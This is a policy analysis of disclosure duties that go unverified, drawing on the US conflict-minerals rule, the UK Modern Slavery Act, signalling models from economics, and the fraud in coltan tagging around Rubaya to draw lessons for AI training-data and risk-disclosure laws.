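# Disclosure Duties Without Verification: What Older Reporting Regimes Predict for AI Transparency Rules

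## What a disclosure duty is and what checking it involves

A disclosure duty is a legal obligation to publish or file information about oneself. Governments have placed such duties on food makers, hospitals, schools, lenders and listed companies, and more recently on AI developers. They do so because a company knows things about its products and practices that buyers, investors and neighbours do not, and it usually has reasons to keep much of that private. If the company must disclose the information, outsiders can act on it, and the company may improve its conduct because it expects them to.

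Much depends on whether anyone checks the disclosed information, and often nobody does. Since 2014 a US rule has required publicly traded companies to report each year on any tantalum, tin, tungsten or gold in the products they make, because the trade in these "conflict minerals" has helped to finance armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. In 2023, 1,017 companies filed such a report with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, searched all the filings and found an independent audit in seven (*Conflict Minerals*, 2024).

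### How it differs from other rules

A disclosure duty requires only an account of behaviour, while a conduct rule orders or forbids the behaviour itself. California's Transparency in Supply Chains Act of 2010 is a disclosure duty. It makes large retailers and manufacturers publish what they do to keep slavery and trafficking out of their supply chains, and a retailer that does nothing can comply by saying so. The federal Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, by contrast, is a conduct rule that bars goods made with forced labour in China from entering the United States. The conflict-minerals rule is a disclosure duty. A company that discovers its purchases supported the fighting only has to report the discovery and faces no sanction for the purchases, according to the Mining.com article *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says*.

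According to Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, a standard or a tax gives a company an unambiguous signal about what to change, while a disclosure requirement leaves open whether, when and how to change anything and relies on readers' reactions to create pressure. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, observe that governments tend to choose disclosure when rules, taxes or subsidies prove impractical. But if a conduct rule was impractical because nobody could observe the conduct, a duty to report on that conduct has the same problem.

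Unlike a disclosure duty, a licence gives an authority the power to stop an activity, because the company needs permission before it acts. In England, for example, it is a criminal offence to provide a regulated care service without registering with the Care Quality Commission, the sector's inspectorate, as the UK government's *Government response to House of Lords Modern Slavery Act 2015 Committee report* (2024) notes. But a licence does not guarantee scrutiny. The Lords committee had complained that registration does not mean anyone inspects a care company for labour exploitation.

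With a voluntary report, the company decides whether to publish, what to include and when to stop. Companies often put required and voluntary disclosures in the same document. For example, 42 of the companies that filed on conflict minerals in 2023 also described their inquiries into cobalt, which the conflict minerals rule does not cover.

### Compliance, accuracy and effect

Any disclosure regime raises three separate questions. *Compliance* is whether the discloser filed the statement as the law requires. *Accuracy* is whether the statement is true and complete. *Effect* is whether the duty changed anyone's conduct.

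Suppose a state requires the 100 paper mills along a river to publish how much water they take from it each year. Ninety-six mills report on time, and the environment minister announces a 96 per cent success. A university team then puts flow gauges on the intake pipes of 20 of those mills and finds that 11 took at least a quarter more water than they reported. The minister's percentage measures how many mills reported on time, not how accurate their reports were. The next year the reported total falls by 15 per cent because several mills have switched from estimating their intake from pump capacity to estimating it from tonnes of paper sold, which gives a smaller number. The gauges show no change, but anyone who saw only the published figures would conclude that the duty had cut water use by 15 per cent.

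Disclosure can also fail when the figures are accurate. If every mill fitted a gauge and published exact figures, but no farmer, angler or newspaper ever looked at them, the disclosure would probably have no effect.

When US law began requiring factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals, total releases fell, but Fung and colleagues note that some manufacturers made only "paper" changes to their definitions or estimation methods. They also note that manufacturers had promised drastic cuts nearly a year before the first figures came out, so a duty can have an effect before there is any statement to check. With food labels, compliance was good but accuracy was poor. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples of packaged food and found that 48 per cent of products misrepresented their vitamin A and C content. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen,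 Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as a warning to anyone who wants "nutrition labels" for AI.

Fung and colleagues distinguish between a policy that has effects and one that is effective. A shopper who uses the nutrition label to pick biscuits low in calories but high in saturated fat has changed her behavior, so the label has had an effect, but it has not helped reduce heart disease, which was Congress's goal. Similarly, experts and people in the industry told GAO that the conflict minerals rule had pushed companies to trace their supplies more carefully, but GAO's statistical analysis found no evidence that it had reduced violence in eastern Congo. In June 2026 two leaders of the House Financial Services Committee called the rule ineffective and urged the president to let the SEC lift or overhaul it, according to Ripon Advance's *Hill, Huizenga call on Trump to help reinforce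 U.S. access* (2026). Their complaint is about the rule's effect, and its merit does not depend on whether companies' filings are true.

### The parts of verification

Verification is any process in which someone other than the discloser establishes whether a statement is true and complete. It has several parts, and few regimes include all of them.

A *register* is a public list of who must file and what each has filed. The SEC publishes every conflict-minerals report in an online database, but each company decides for itself whether the rule covers its products, so the database doesn't show which companies should have filed but didn't. Filings fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022. SEC officials suggested mergers, companies leaving the stock market and changes in business practice as possible causes, while people in the industry suspected that some firms no longer expected any enforcement.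 A full register would do much to settle which explanation is right. Britain has a government registry of modern slavery statements, but the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys notes that companies upload to it voluntarily, so a missing entry doesn't prove that a company failed to comply.

A *fixed template* sets the same questions, units and format for everyone. This makes statements comparable and omissions easier to notice, because a missing answer leaves a blank box. California once did not prescribe a format for certain privacy disclosures, and critics called the results "functionally useless". Shen and colleagues expect similar problems with the state's law on AI training data, which has no template.

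*Ground truth* is evidence about the disclosed fact that exists independently of the discloser's own account. For the mills, it is the gauge. For minerals, it is mostly documents, and in 2016 GAO warned that the documents about origin that smelters and refiners rely on may be open to fraud. UN investigators have since reported smugglers using the documents of tracing schemes to launder illicit ore into the official supply. In chemical "fingerprinting", a laboratory instead compares the metal's composition with that of samples from known mines. The refiner Metalor and the University of Lausanne have developed such a test for gold. Other facts leave hardly any independent trace. Fung and colleagues give the example of medical errors, which usually happen with few people present, and the patient, the nurse and even the doctor may be unaware of them.

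Ground truth is of little use unless someone has the right to examine it. An *independent checker with access* is a person or body, separate from the discloser, with the right to see the evidence and the skill to judge it. In Los Angeles County, inspectors grade restaurant kitchens using a 100-point checklist, and each restaurant must display its A, B or C in its window. Early research credited the scheme with cleaner kitchens and fewer hospital admissions for food-borne illness, though later work has disputed the health result.

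When an outside auditor does the checking, the result is *assurance*, the auditor's opinion on a statement. "Limited" assurance involves less testing than "reasonable" assurance, but either opinion is only as useful as the question it answers. The auditor of a conflict-minerals report gives an opinion on whether the company designed its inquiries in line with a recognised framework and whether it made the inquiries it describes. The auditor gives no opinion on where the metal came from, so even the seven audited filings of 2023 offered no outside confirmation of its origin, which was the fact Congress cared about.

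A *penalty* is a consequence for failing to file or for filing something false. If a law punishes only the failure to file, filing a false statement is safer than filing none. The size of the penalty matters too. A mill that faces a small fine for a blank form, and a lawsuit from downstream farmers for an honest one, will be tempted to leave the form blank. Shen and colleagues make this argument about AI developers, for whom an honest list of training data may invite copyright claims.

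Checking also involves *outside readers able to use the information*. According to Fung and colleagues, the information has to matter to the reader's own goals, reach the reader at the time and place of the decision, and be comprehensible. Labels on hazardous substances at work had little impact partly because workers had few other jobs to go to. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, examined eighteen policies and concluded that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was supposed to serve. Specialists can do some of the reading for everyone else. Environmental groups, for example, turned the toxic-release figures into rankings of factories that anyone could search by postcode. Competitors may have the strongest motive to check, and sometimes they do. POM Wonderful, which sells pomegranate juice, sued Coca-Cola over a juice label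 under a federal statute that lets rivals, though not consumers, sue over deceptive claims.

*Protected insiders* are employees, contractors or suppliers who know the facts and can report them without losing their jobs or their right to stay in the country. They matter most where the facts are hard to establish any other way. For example, no laboratory test can show whether a worker received the wage that a company reports. The Lords committee wanted secure reporting routes that would limit what labour inspectors tell immigration enforcement about a worker's status. The UK government replied that it was considering protective measures.

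Finally, the *burden of proof* determines who loses when there is little evidence. Under an ordinary disclosure duty, anyone who doubts a company's statement has to show that it is false, usually with evidence that only the company holds. A *rebuttable presumption* reverses this by treating a fact as established unless the company disproves it. Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, for example, customs officers presume that goods from the Xinjiang region are products of forced labour, and the importer has to prove otherwise. Under the conflict-minerals rule, an estimated 62 per cent of the companies that investigated their supply chains in depth for their 2023 filings reported that they could not determine whether their minerals came from Congo or its neighbours. The rule allows that answer, whereas under a presumption it would keep the goods out.

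### Duties that nobody is paid to enforce

*Verification machinery* means a named checker with a budget, access to evidence, a standard to check against and a consequence to impose. A legislature can create a disclosure duty without any of these parts, or it can create several of them on paper and give the work to an agency that never does it. US law required the Department of Commerce to assess the accuracy of the conflict-minerals audits and to report by January 2013. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that by July 2016 the department had neither submitted the report nor made a plan for one. GAO recommended that the department acquire the necessary skills and start, but it had not done so by February 2023.

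In Britain the Home Secretary can ask a court to order a company to publish the annual statement required by section 54 of the Modern Slavery Act 2015. By December 2024 no Home Secretary had done so. Foot Anstey's *Modern Slavery Act* gives the government's reason as the expected costs and difficulties, and Linklaters' *UK government responds to House of Lords select committee report* adds that the difficulties were in assessing compliance. The power therefore went unused partly for lack of checking, which would also have hindered the use of a heavier sanction.

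In 2017 SEC staff announced that they would not recommend enforcement against companies that left the due-diligence section out of their conflict-minerals filings. The announcement does not bind the SEC's commissioners, but people in the industry told GAO that some companies took it to mean they would not be penalized. Even well-staffed agencies limit how much they check and enforce. The FDA obtained two court injunctions over misleading food labels between 1998 and 2008, and both it and the Department of Agriculture stopped verifying labels by random sampling. California's AB 2013, a new AI law on training data, does not assign enforcement to any particular agency.

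### The regimes worth comparing

Conflict minerals, modern slavery and emissions rules are useful precedents because each requires a different kind of statement. Companies report on an inquiry under the conflict-minerals rule, list the steps they have taken under modern slavery laws, and give a number under emissions rules. The AI laws contain requirements similar to all three. AB 2013 and the EU AI Act require descriptions of training data, and California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The older duties have also existed long enough for auditors and researchers to study their results. Emissions reporting is especially valuable as evidence because it allows a comparison between checked and unchecked numbers. In the European Union's carbon market, an accredited outside verifier has to check a plant's reported tonnage, whereas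 the American toxic-release figures rest largely on the factories' own estimates.

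## When an unchecked statement still carries information

A statement that nobody has checked can still be worth believing if the company knows that somebody could check it. A grocer who marks a closed box "ten oranges" has little reason to lie, because the buyer will soon open it. In four papers published between 1979 and 1982, economists worked out how much a reader can infer when checking is free, when it is impossible and when it costs money. Their results give a fairly definite prediction of how companies will write the statements that disclosure laws require.

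### When anyone can check

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) models a seller who knows how good a product is and buyers who do not. After the sale, the buyers can check the seller's claims at no cost and enforce a warranty, so the seller gains nothing by lying. But the seller can still be vague or say nothing. For example, someone selling a one-ounce diamond can truthfully say that it weighs at least half an ounce. Grossman found that the seller will still tell the whole truth, even as a monopolist selling to strangers who will never buy again.

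Grossman's example is a box that holds up to 100 apples. If the label reads "at least six apples", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written seven and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who may conceal any of his data about a product but may not misreport it. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

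Suppose companies' quality scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers at first assume a silent company is average, which is 50. Every company above 50 then does better by publishing its score. The silent companies now score between 0 and 50 and average 25, so every company above 25 publishes too. The average of those left falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and after seven rounds only companies scoring below 0.8 are still silent. Economists call this unravelling. If everyone works through these rounds in their heads, the companies disclose at once.

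Unravelling stops early if companies lose something by publishing. Suppose the loss is equivalent to 5 points, perhaps because the published facts invite lawsuits. A company that scores 10 then ends up with 5 whether it publishes or stays in a silent group whose scores run from 0 to 10 and average 5. Companies that score below 10 keep quiet. If the loss is 25 points, half of all companies keep quiet.

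In Grossman's model, sellers disclose without a legal requirement if checking is free and lying is illegal. So when a government needs to compel a statement, one of these conditions has probably failed, often because checking isn't free.

### When nobody can check

Grossman also considered claims that are too expensive to verify, such as a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer specialist in the world. Any doctor can make that claim, so patients learn nothing from it. If sellers have no other way to distinguish themselves, buyers offer them all the same price, which is too low for the good ones. A seller can sometimes avoid this by making a promise that depends on an outcome both sides will be able to observe. For example, a lawyer who cannot prove her skill can ask for $10,000 if she wins and only $1,000 if she loses.

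A free, unverifiable message, which economists call cheap talk, can still convey information when the sender's and reader's interests partly agree. In the model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the sender knows a number and the reader wants to choose an action that matches it, but the sender would like the action to be somewhat higher. Crawford and Sobel proved that the sender reveals only which interval the number lies in, and that the message is more informative the closer the two sides' interests are. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected mistakes in one of the proofs, and the theorem stands.

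Wolitzky (2024, *Lecture 4*) shows that when the number is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, each interval is wider than the one below it by four times the sender's bias, the amount by which the sender wants to be overestimated. On a scale from 0 to 100, a sender with a bias of 2 points can credibly use five grades: 0–4, 4–16, 16–36, 36–64 and 64–100. A sender with a bias of 10 points can credibly use only two, below 30 and above 30.

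The boundary falls at 30 because a sender whose number is exactly 30 is indifferent between the two messages. That sender wants the reader to act on 40, and the reader acts on 15 after the low message and 65 after the high one, both 25 points away. Finer grades would not last, because if readers believed the message "exactly 40", every sender at 30 would use it. Once the bias reaches 25 points, no message conveys anything.

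Most companies under a disclosure duty want readers to think as well of them as possible, whatever the truth is, which is a far larger bias than 25 points. Wolitzky notes that cheap talk conveys nothing if the sender always wants the reader to take the same action, such as saying yes.

An unchecked comparison can still carry information when the speaker gains equally from either answer. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller with two goods tells a buyer who wants at most one of them which is better. The seller earns the same from either sale, so it has no reason to name the wrong one, and its advice raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a company's unverified report might credibly indicate which of two suppliers is riskier, if the company loses no more by naming one than the other. The report could not show how risky either supplier is. Wolitzky doubts that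 the seller would stay honest if it preferred one sale even slightly.

### Checking only some statements

According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, verifiable disclosure and cheap talk are opposite ends of a continuum. Most disclosure regimes fall between them, because checking is possible but costs money.

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, showed that checking only some reports can be enough. An investor funds a firm's project, and only the firm knows how much the project earned unless someone pays for an audit. In the best contract, the firm either pays a fixed sum and is not audited, or declares that it cannot pay and is audited. If the fixed sum is 40 and earnings are spread evenly from 0 to 100, only the 40 per cent of firms that say they cannot pay are audited. The other 60 per cent need no audit, since no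 firm gains by overstating its earnings.

An inspector can use the same reasoning to decide where to look under a disclosure duty. A paper mill that reports heavy water use has little reason to exaggerate, so the inspector should go to the mills that report very little water use for the amount of paper they sell.

Townsend then showed that even suspicious reports do not all need an audit. If auditors choose firms at random, the threat of an audit can keep the rest honest at a lower cost. He gives bank inspections and tax audits as examples. The harsher the penalty for a firm caught cheating, the fewer audits the investor needs. If the penalty could be increased without limit, the chance of an audit could fall almost to zero, but some chance would have to remain to discourage cheating. Townsend assumes that an audit always uncovers the truth, which makes his result much less useful for cases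 such as unrecorded medical errors.

### What it takes to deter a misstatement

In Townsend's model, a firm reports honestly if honesty leaves it at least as well off as a false claim would, allowing for the chance of an audit. The condition becomes very simple for a company that cares only about expected money. Suppose a misstatement brings a gain *G*, the penalty is *F*, and the chance that the company has to pay it is *p*. On average the misstatement earns *G* − *p* × *F*, and honesty earns nothing extra. The company is therefore deterred when

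*p* × *F* > *G*

or, put another way, when the chance of detection is greater than *G* divided by *F*.

A hypothetical AI developer with a turnover of $20 billion gains $10 million by keeping a required statement vague, perhaps because a precise one would bring copyright claims. We assume for now that the law treats the vagueness as a violation. The table applies three penalties, based on the ceilings in California's unfair competition law (a likely route for enforcing AB 2013), California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act.

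| Penalty | Break-even chance of detection | Result for the developer if detection is certain |
|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | 400,000% (impossible) | gains $9,997,500 |
| $1 million | 1,000% (impossible) | gains $9 million |
| 3% of turnover, or $600 million | 1.67%, or 1 in 60 | loses $590 million |

These figures are only illustrative, because the gain is made up and a court or regulator may impose much less than the maximum. But the first two penalties would not deter even if detection were certain, as long as they apply only once. Taking back the gain as well would help a little, but the $1 million penalty would then deter only if the chance of detection were above 91 per cent.

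Counting many violations changes the result much more. If every day of a year counted as a separate violation, a $2,500 penalty would total $912,500, still less than a tenth of the gain. A $1 million penalty would total $365 million, and the break-even chance would drop to 2.7 per cent. If a court instead counted each of a million users as a violation, even the $2,500 penalty would total $2.5 billion, and its break-even chance would be 0.4 per cent, lower than that of the fine based on turnover. A reader therefore learns little from the size of a penalty without knowing how violations are counted.

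The chance of being caught and fined also depends on four things going right. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a competent person reads the statement closely, a 30 per cent chance that this reader spots the problem, a 50 per cent chance that the authority then opens a case, and a 50 per cent chance that it wins. The combined chance is 1.5 per cent, and the $600 million fine just fails to deter. Doubling any one of the four chances would be enough to deter, and paying for more readers may be easier than passing a law with a bigger fine.

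### Whether readers notice what is missing

Unravelling depends on readers noticing when a company discloses nothing and assuming the worst. Without a full register of the companies the duty covers, readers cannot tell whether a silent company is hiding something or is not covered.

An omission within a statement is harder to detect than a missing statement. Milgrom's proof of full disclosure requires that the buyer can verify even the claim "I have reported everything I know". He also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that each unreported fact is no more favourable than the least favourable reported one. But this inference works only if the buyer knows how many facts there were. For example, a list of ten well-run suppliers is hard to interpret without knowing whether the company has twelve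 suppliers or a thousand.

A company may also claim not to know its own score. Suppose that half of all companies really don't know theirs, and readers can't tell which half. Silence is then weaker evidence of a bad score, and any informed company that scores below about 41 does better by staying silent, as if it didn't know. Some of the conflict-minerals filers that said they could not determine where their metal came from were surely being honest, but a reader can't tell which.

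Many people don't draw the right conclusion from silence, even when it is obvious. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders could disclose or withhold private information. They disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what the senders withheld. The senders' expectations of how receivers would react were accurate on average, so they had good reason to withhold bad news.

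A few naive readers are enough to stop unravelling. Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021), in *Spin Doctors*, model some receivers as naive, meaning they assume a silent sender is average. If a quarter of readers are naive, companies scoring below 20 on the scale from 0 to 100 stay silent. If half are naive, companies scoring below 33 do.

In an experiment by Deversi and colleagues, receivers became more sophisticated over 15 rounds. They received information about their payoffs after each round, but readers of company statements rarely get such feedback. If nobody checks a statement, nobody finds out how misleading it was, so readers are no better at judging the next year's statement.

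### Why companies choose vagueness over lying

A company with something to hide can lie, or it can publish something true but vague. For example, a company that phones two of its suppliers every January can truthfully say "We regularly assess our suppliers." Unless the law requires precision, nobody can punish the company for making a false statement.

Suppose the invented developer would gain $10 million from a vague statement and $12 million from a lie. Lying is the better choice only if its expected cost is below $2 million. With a $600 million fine and a 1.5 per cent chance of detection, the expected cost is $9 million, so the developer prefers to be vague. With a single $1 million fine at the same odds, the expected cost is only $15,000, which is too little on its own to deter the lie. But lying can also bring lawsuits from investors and customers, and any employee who knows the truth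 could reveal it. Raising the penalty for false statements therefore tends to make companies vague instead of dishonest, and it does much less to make vague companies candid.

Grossman's buyers assume the worst quality consistent with what the seller says, so vagueness would not help a seller facing them. It helps when some readers are less suspicious, and Deversi and colleagues tested this. Each sender received a whole number from 0 to 5 and earned more the higher the receiver guessed, while the receiver earned more for an accurate guess. In one version the sender could disclose the exact number or nothing. In the other the sender could announce any range that contained the number, and the most common message was the range from the true number up to 5, such as "2 to 5" from a sender with a 2. A sophisticated receiver should read that as a 2, but a naive one takes the middle of the range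 and guesses 3.5. Deversi and colleagues compare this to a college that ranks tenth and calls itself a "top 10 college".

Fewer senders disclosed anything when they had to give the exact number or stay silent than when they could give a range. In the model, receivers' guesses are still more accurate on average under the exact rule, whatever the share of naive receivers. The experimental results pointed the same way. The difference was statistically significant among senders who acted in their own interest, but not across all senders, because a few who held the highest number failed to disclose it. The exact rule helped naive receivers, but sophisticated ones did no better and sometimes did worse, since they could already infer what the ranges concealed.

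A disclosure duty with a fixed template goes further than the experiment's rule requiring exact messages, because it forbids silence as well as vagueness. But the experiment allowed only true messages, whereas a company that has to publish an exact figure can make one up. If nobody can check the figure, a ban on vagueness may lead a company that would have been vague to lie instead.

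## Reporting on an inquiry: conflict minerals

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of July 2010, requires companies to investigate where certain metals in their products came from and to report on the investigation. It does not require them to find the origin, so a company that asks its suppliers, gets no useful reply and reports this has fully complied. According to the SEC, Congress expected the reports to put pressure on armed groups in eastern Congo to stop fighting by cutting them off from the mineral trade.

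### The duty step by step

The SEC issued the detailed rule in August 2012, and companies first filed under it in 2014. GAO lists the four metals and their uses. Tantalum, which smelters extract from an ore called coltan, goes into the capacitors that store energy in phones and computers. Tin goes into solder, tungsten into drill bits and cutting tools, and gold into jewellery and electronics. The Secretary of State can add any other mineral that finances the conflict.

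A listed company that makes hearing aids must first work out whether any of the four metals is necessary to the hearing aids' function or production. Foreign and small companies have the same duty if they file regular reports with the SEC, and so do companies that contract out their manufacturing.

If the answer is yes, the company makes a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry" into whether the metal may have come from Congo or one of nine neighbouring countries. The SEC did not prescribe a method, but the company has to design the inquiry reasonably and conduct it in good faith. The hearing-aid maker would meet that standard if its suppliers gave it reasonably reliable statements that named the smelter and showed that the metal came from outside those countries or from scrap. It would then only have to describe the inquiry on a short document, Form SD.

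If a company has reason to believe that its products may contain newly mined metal from the region, it must exercise "due diligence" by tracing the metal's source and everyone who handled it, and finding out whether armed groups benefited. The company must follow a recognised framework, and nearly all use the one published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Under that framework, a company sets up a management system, identifies and responds to risks in its supply chain, relies on outside audits of smelters and refiners, and reports every year. The company then attaches a "conflict minerals report" to its Form SD. The SEC's original rule required an independent private sector audit of the due diligence to accompany that report.

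The steps give companies a reason not to buy from Congo. A company that buys tantalum from a peaceful, well-run mine there has to trace the metal and write the longer report, while one that can show its tantalum came from Australia only has to file the short form. Under the original rule, the company buying from Congo also had to pay an auditor.

### How the audit lapsed

The 2012 rule also required a company to state, in its report and on its own website, which of its products were "not found to be 'DRC conflict free'" (DRC stands for the Democratic Republic of the Congo). The National Association of Manufacturers, a trade body, sued. In April 2014, in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, a federal appeals court rejected most of the challenge but held that this requirement violated the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress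 it.

The ruling left the inquiry, due diligence and reporting requirements in place. Fifteen days later, the SEC's staff issued guidance saying that companies no longer had to use any of the rule's labels, including "DRC conflict undeterminable", and needed an audit only if they chose to call their products "DRC conflict free". The staff's guidance, not the ruling, made the audit depend on a voluntary label.

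After that, only companies that made the strongest claim had to pay for an audit. None of the 100 filings from 2023 that GAO examined closely made that claim, which helps explain why only seven companies filed an audit that year. Another 114 companies cited the SEC's guidance as their reason for not filing one.

In April 2017, after a lower court entered the final judgment, the staff went further with an announcement on enforcement that removed pressure on companies to investigate, as well as to have the investigation audited. The staff told GAO that the announcement was temporary, but it was still in place in 2024. A review of the rule was then on the SEC's long-term agenda, which meant that action was unlikely within a year.

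Most companies carried on regardless, and an estimated 94 per cent of those that filed in 2023 did due diligence. One person in the industry told GAO that companies keep reporting because of market pressure and fear of losing business. These pressures may not affect companies whose customers don't ask about minerals.

### What the 2023 filings contain

GAO drew its 100 filings at random, so its percentages apply to all 1,017 companies that filed that year, with a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points. The table shows what companies reported about where their metal came from, after the country-of-origin inquiry and after due diligence. Each column covers only the companies that took that step.

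| Reported answer | After the first inquiry | After due diligence |
|---|---|---|
| May have come from Congo or its neighbours | 47% | 33% |
| Did not come from there | 15% | 0% |
| All scrap or recycled | 1% | 0% |
| Could not determine | 33% | 62% |
| No clear answer | 4% | 5% |

Companies were less certain about where their metal came from after investigating further. Only six of the 100 skipped due diligence, so several of those that had first said their metal came from outside the region or from scrap must have gone on to do it. None of them gave their original answer at the end.

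With practice, more companies have reached a preliminary view of where their metal came from, but there is no sign that they have become better at determining its origin through due diligence. The share that reached a preliminary view rose from 49 per cent in 2015 to 63 per cent in 2023, mostly because more companies found that their metal might come from the region. After due diligence, 53 per cent could not determine the origin in 2022, according to GAO's previous review, and 62 per cent could not in 2023. The samples are too small to show that things got worse. Jeff Schwartz, a law professor at the University of Utah, concluded in 2016 that the filings held too little information about supply chains for the law to work as intended. He blamed the statute, the SEC's rules and the companies' efforts.

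Of the companies that did due diligence, 15 per cent (about 14 in the sample) reported whether their metal had financed armed groups, and all of them said it had not. They may all have been right, but a company that found or suspected a link to an armed group had a strong reason to report that it "could not determine" the answer, as most of its competitors did.

Companies can also try in good faith to trace their minerals and fail. An estimated 95 per cent of filers relied on surveys of their suppliers, who passed the questions on to their own suppliers, and so on back towards the smelter. A company may have around 1,000 suppliers spread over many tiers. Of the companies that ran a survey, 42 per cent reported that some suppliers had not replied, and 43 per cent of all filers reported incomplete or inaccurate answers. Some suppliers list the smelters behind everything they sell, not just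 what the customer bought, so the hearing-aid maker may receive the names of smelters that have nothing to do with its hearing aids.

### Smelters as the choke point

Researchers have mapped about 2,800 mines in eastern Congo alone, and thousands of manufacturers use the metals. The ore passes through a fairly small number of smelters and refiners on its way to those manufacturers. Once a smelter has mixed ore from several places in a furnace, the records that came with each bag no longer correspond to any particular piece of metal, so anyone who wants to check the metal's origin has to do it at the smelter or earlier.

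The Responsible Minerals Initiative, an industry body, runs the main audit programme for smelters, the Responsible Minerals Assurance Process. An estimated 79 per cent of the 2023 filers used data from such a programme. Typically a company compares the smelters its suppliers named with the programme's list of approved smelters. The SEC encouraged this when it issued the rule, explaining that a company could believe a supplier's statement if the smelter had a "conflict-free" designation from a recognised industry group.

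The auditors examine the smelter's procedures. When the European Commission recognised the programme under the EU's conflict-minerals regulation in 2025, it described the audits as assessing management systems and sourcing practices. The programme's standard for tin and tantalum carries a disclaimer that an audit does not determine whether the smelter's material is conflict-free. Manufacturers often treat an audit as evidence that the material is conflict-free anyway. Samsung, for instance, cited a Chinese smelter's audit when it said it had no concerns about the smelter, which had been accused of using conflict coltan.

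Manufacturers also see little of what the auditors see. Smelters treat their sources as commercial secrets, so some programmes publish only a risk category for each smelter, and others publish one combined list of countries for all their smelters. Even a diligent manufacturer that relies on such a list cannot learn which country its own tantalum came from. In 2014 the US Commerce Department published a list of all known processing facilities but reported that it could not tell which of them handled metal that financed armed groups.

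### Tags and the coltan from Rubaya

The evidence of an ore's origin before it reaches the smelter is mostly a tag. At a mine that inspectors have validated as free of conflict, an official bags the ore and attaches a numbered tag, which stays on the bag until export. The largest tagging scheme for tin, tantalum and tungsten is ITSCI, which the International Tin Association ran until an independent non-profit took over in May 2026. Because the tag is attached to the bag rather than the ore, anyone who can get a tag can pass off smuggled ore as legal.

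In April 2022 the campaign group Global Witness reported that ITSCI's scheme had let ore from unvalidated mines, some of them under armed occupation, pass as ore from validated ones. UN investigators reported in December 2023 that due diligence had collapsed in one territory of North Kivu province. In April 2024 the Rwandan-backed rebel group M23 captured the mines around Rubaya, in the same province.

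Rubaya supplies about 15 per cent of the world's tantalum. According to Global Witness' *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026), M23 taxes production and trade there, and UN experts put the proceeds at $800,000 a month. The experts also estimated that smugglers took over 120 tonnes of coltan a month to Rwanda between May and October 2024. Four traders told Global Witness that coltan they had smuggled from Rubaya received ITSCI tags. One smuggler said he called the Rwandan mining authorities, who brought as many tags as he needed.

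Global Witness then used customs records to identify eight smelters that processed most of the coltan exported from Rwanda between January 2023 and September 2025. All eight passed their industry audits in 2024 and 2025. Global Witness concluded that at least four had probably processed Rubaya coltan.

An auditor can miss this fraud even after checking whether a mine could plausibly have produced the ore that a smelter bought from it. Suppose a Rwandan mine can produce 10 tonnes a year, and its owner sells 8 tonnes under its name to each of three smelters. Each smelter's auditor sees a plausible purchase, although at least 14 of the 24 tonnes must have come from somewhere else. The fraud shows up only if someone adds the three purchases together, and Global Witness found that auditors usually don't know who else buys from a mine, or how much.

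The accused organisations dispute much of this. ITSCI (2026) objects that the investigation identifies no specific shipment that financed the conflict, relies on old allegations and ignores real growth in Rwandan mining. It says that state agents receive tags every two weeks, in numbers based on what each mine can plausibly produce, and that it suspended four of the named exporters in 2025 and 2026. The Responsible Minerals Initiative told Global Witness that ore can sit in a warehouse for a year or more, so auditors may not yet have reviewed a shipment that appears in customs records. *RMI Statement Regarding Global Witness Report on Coltan* (2026) concedes that the market creates "serious incentives to work outside of or to subvert formal trade systems".

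The objection about shipments has some force. The traders' accounts and the customs data make it likely that conflict coltan reached these smelters, but they do not show which products it ended up in. They are still better evidence of origin than anything in the companies' filings. ITSCI's defence also includes an admission that it recorded 184 incidents in 2025 involving implausible quantities or misused tags, 44 of them at its highest risk level. Other countries recorded 3,264 tonnes of tantalum imports from Rwanda that year, while only 2,038 tonnes of exports passed through ITSCI. ITSCI reasonably cites this gap as proof that it does not control the whole trade, but the gap also means that more than a third of the recorded trade moved outside the best-known tracing system.

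Suspension doesn't necessarily put an exporter out of business either. Three of the suspended exporters switched to another tracing programme. Traders told Global Witness that two companies bought conflict coltan while working with the rival scheme Better Mining, which denies tagging any such ore. The checkers also disagree with each other. The Responsible Minerals Initiative dropped ITSCI from its approved list in October 2022, so smelters that bought through ITSCI had to do extra checks, according to Bizcommunity's *Responsible Minerals Initiative cuts ITSCI from approved traceability list*. In 2024 it declined to restore recognition because of "important gaps", according to the *RMI Update on ITSCI Recognition and Great Lakes Region Due Diligence*. ITSCI says it had paused the process itself the previous December. Global Witness notes in a press release carried by allAfrica (2026) that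 industry helped to design, finance and run these systems, which raises questions about auditors' independence in every field, not only mining.

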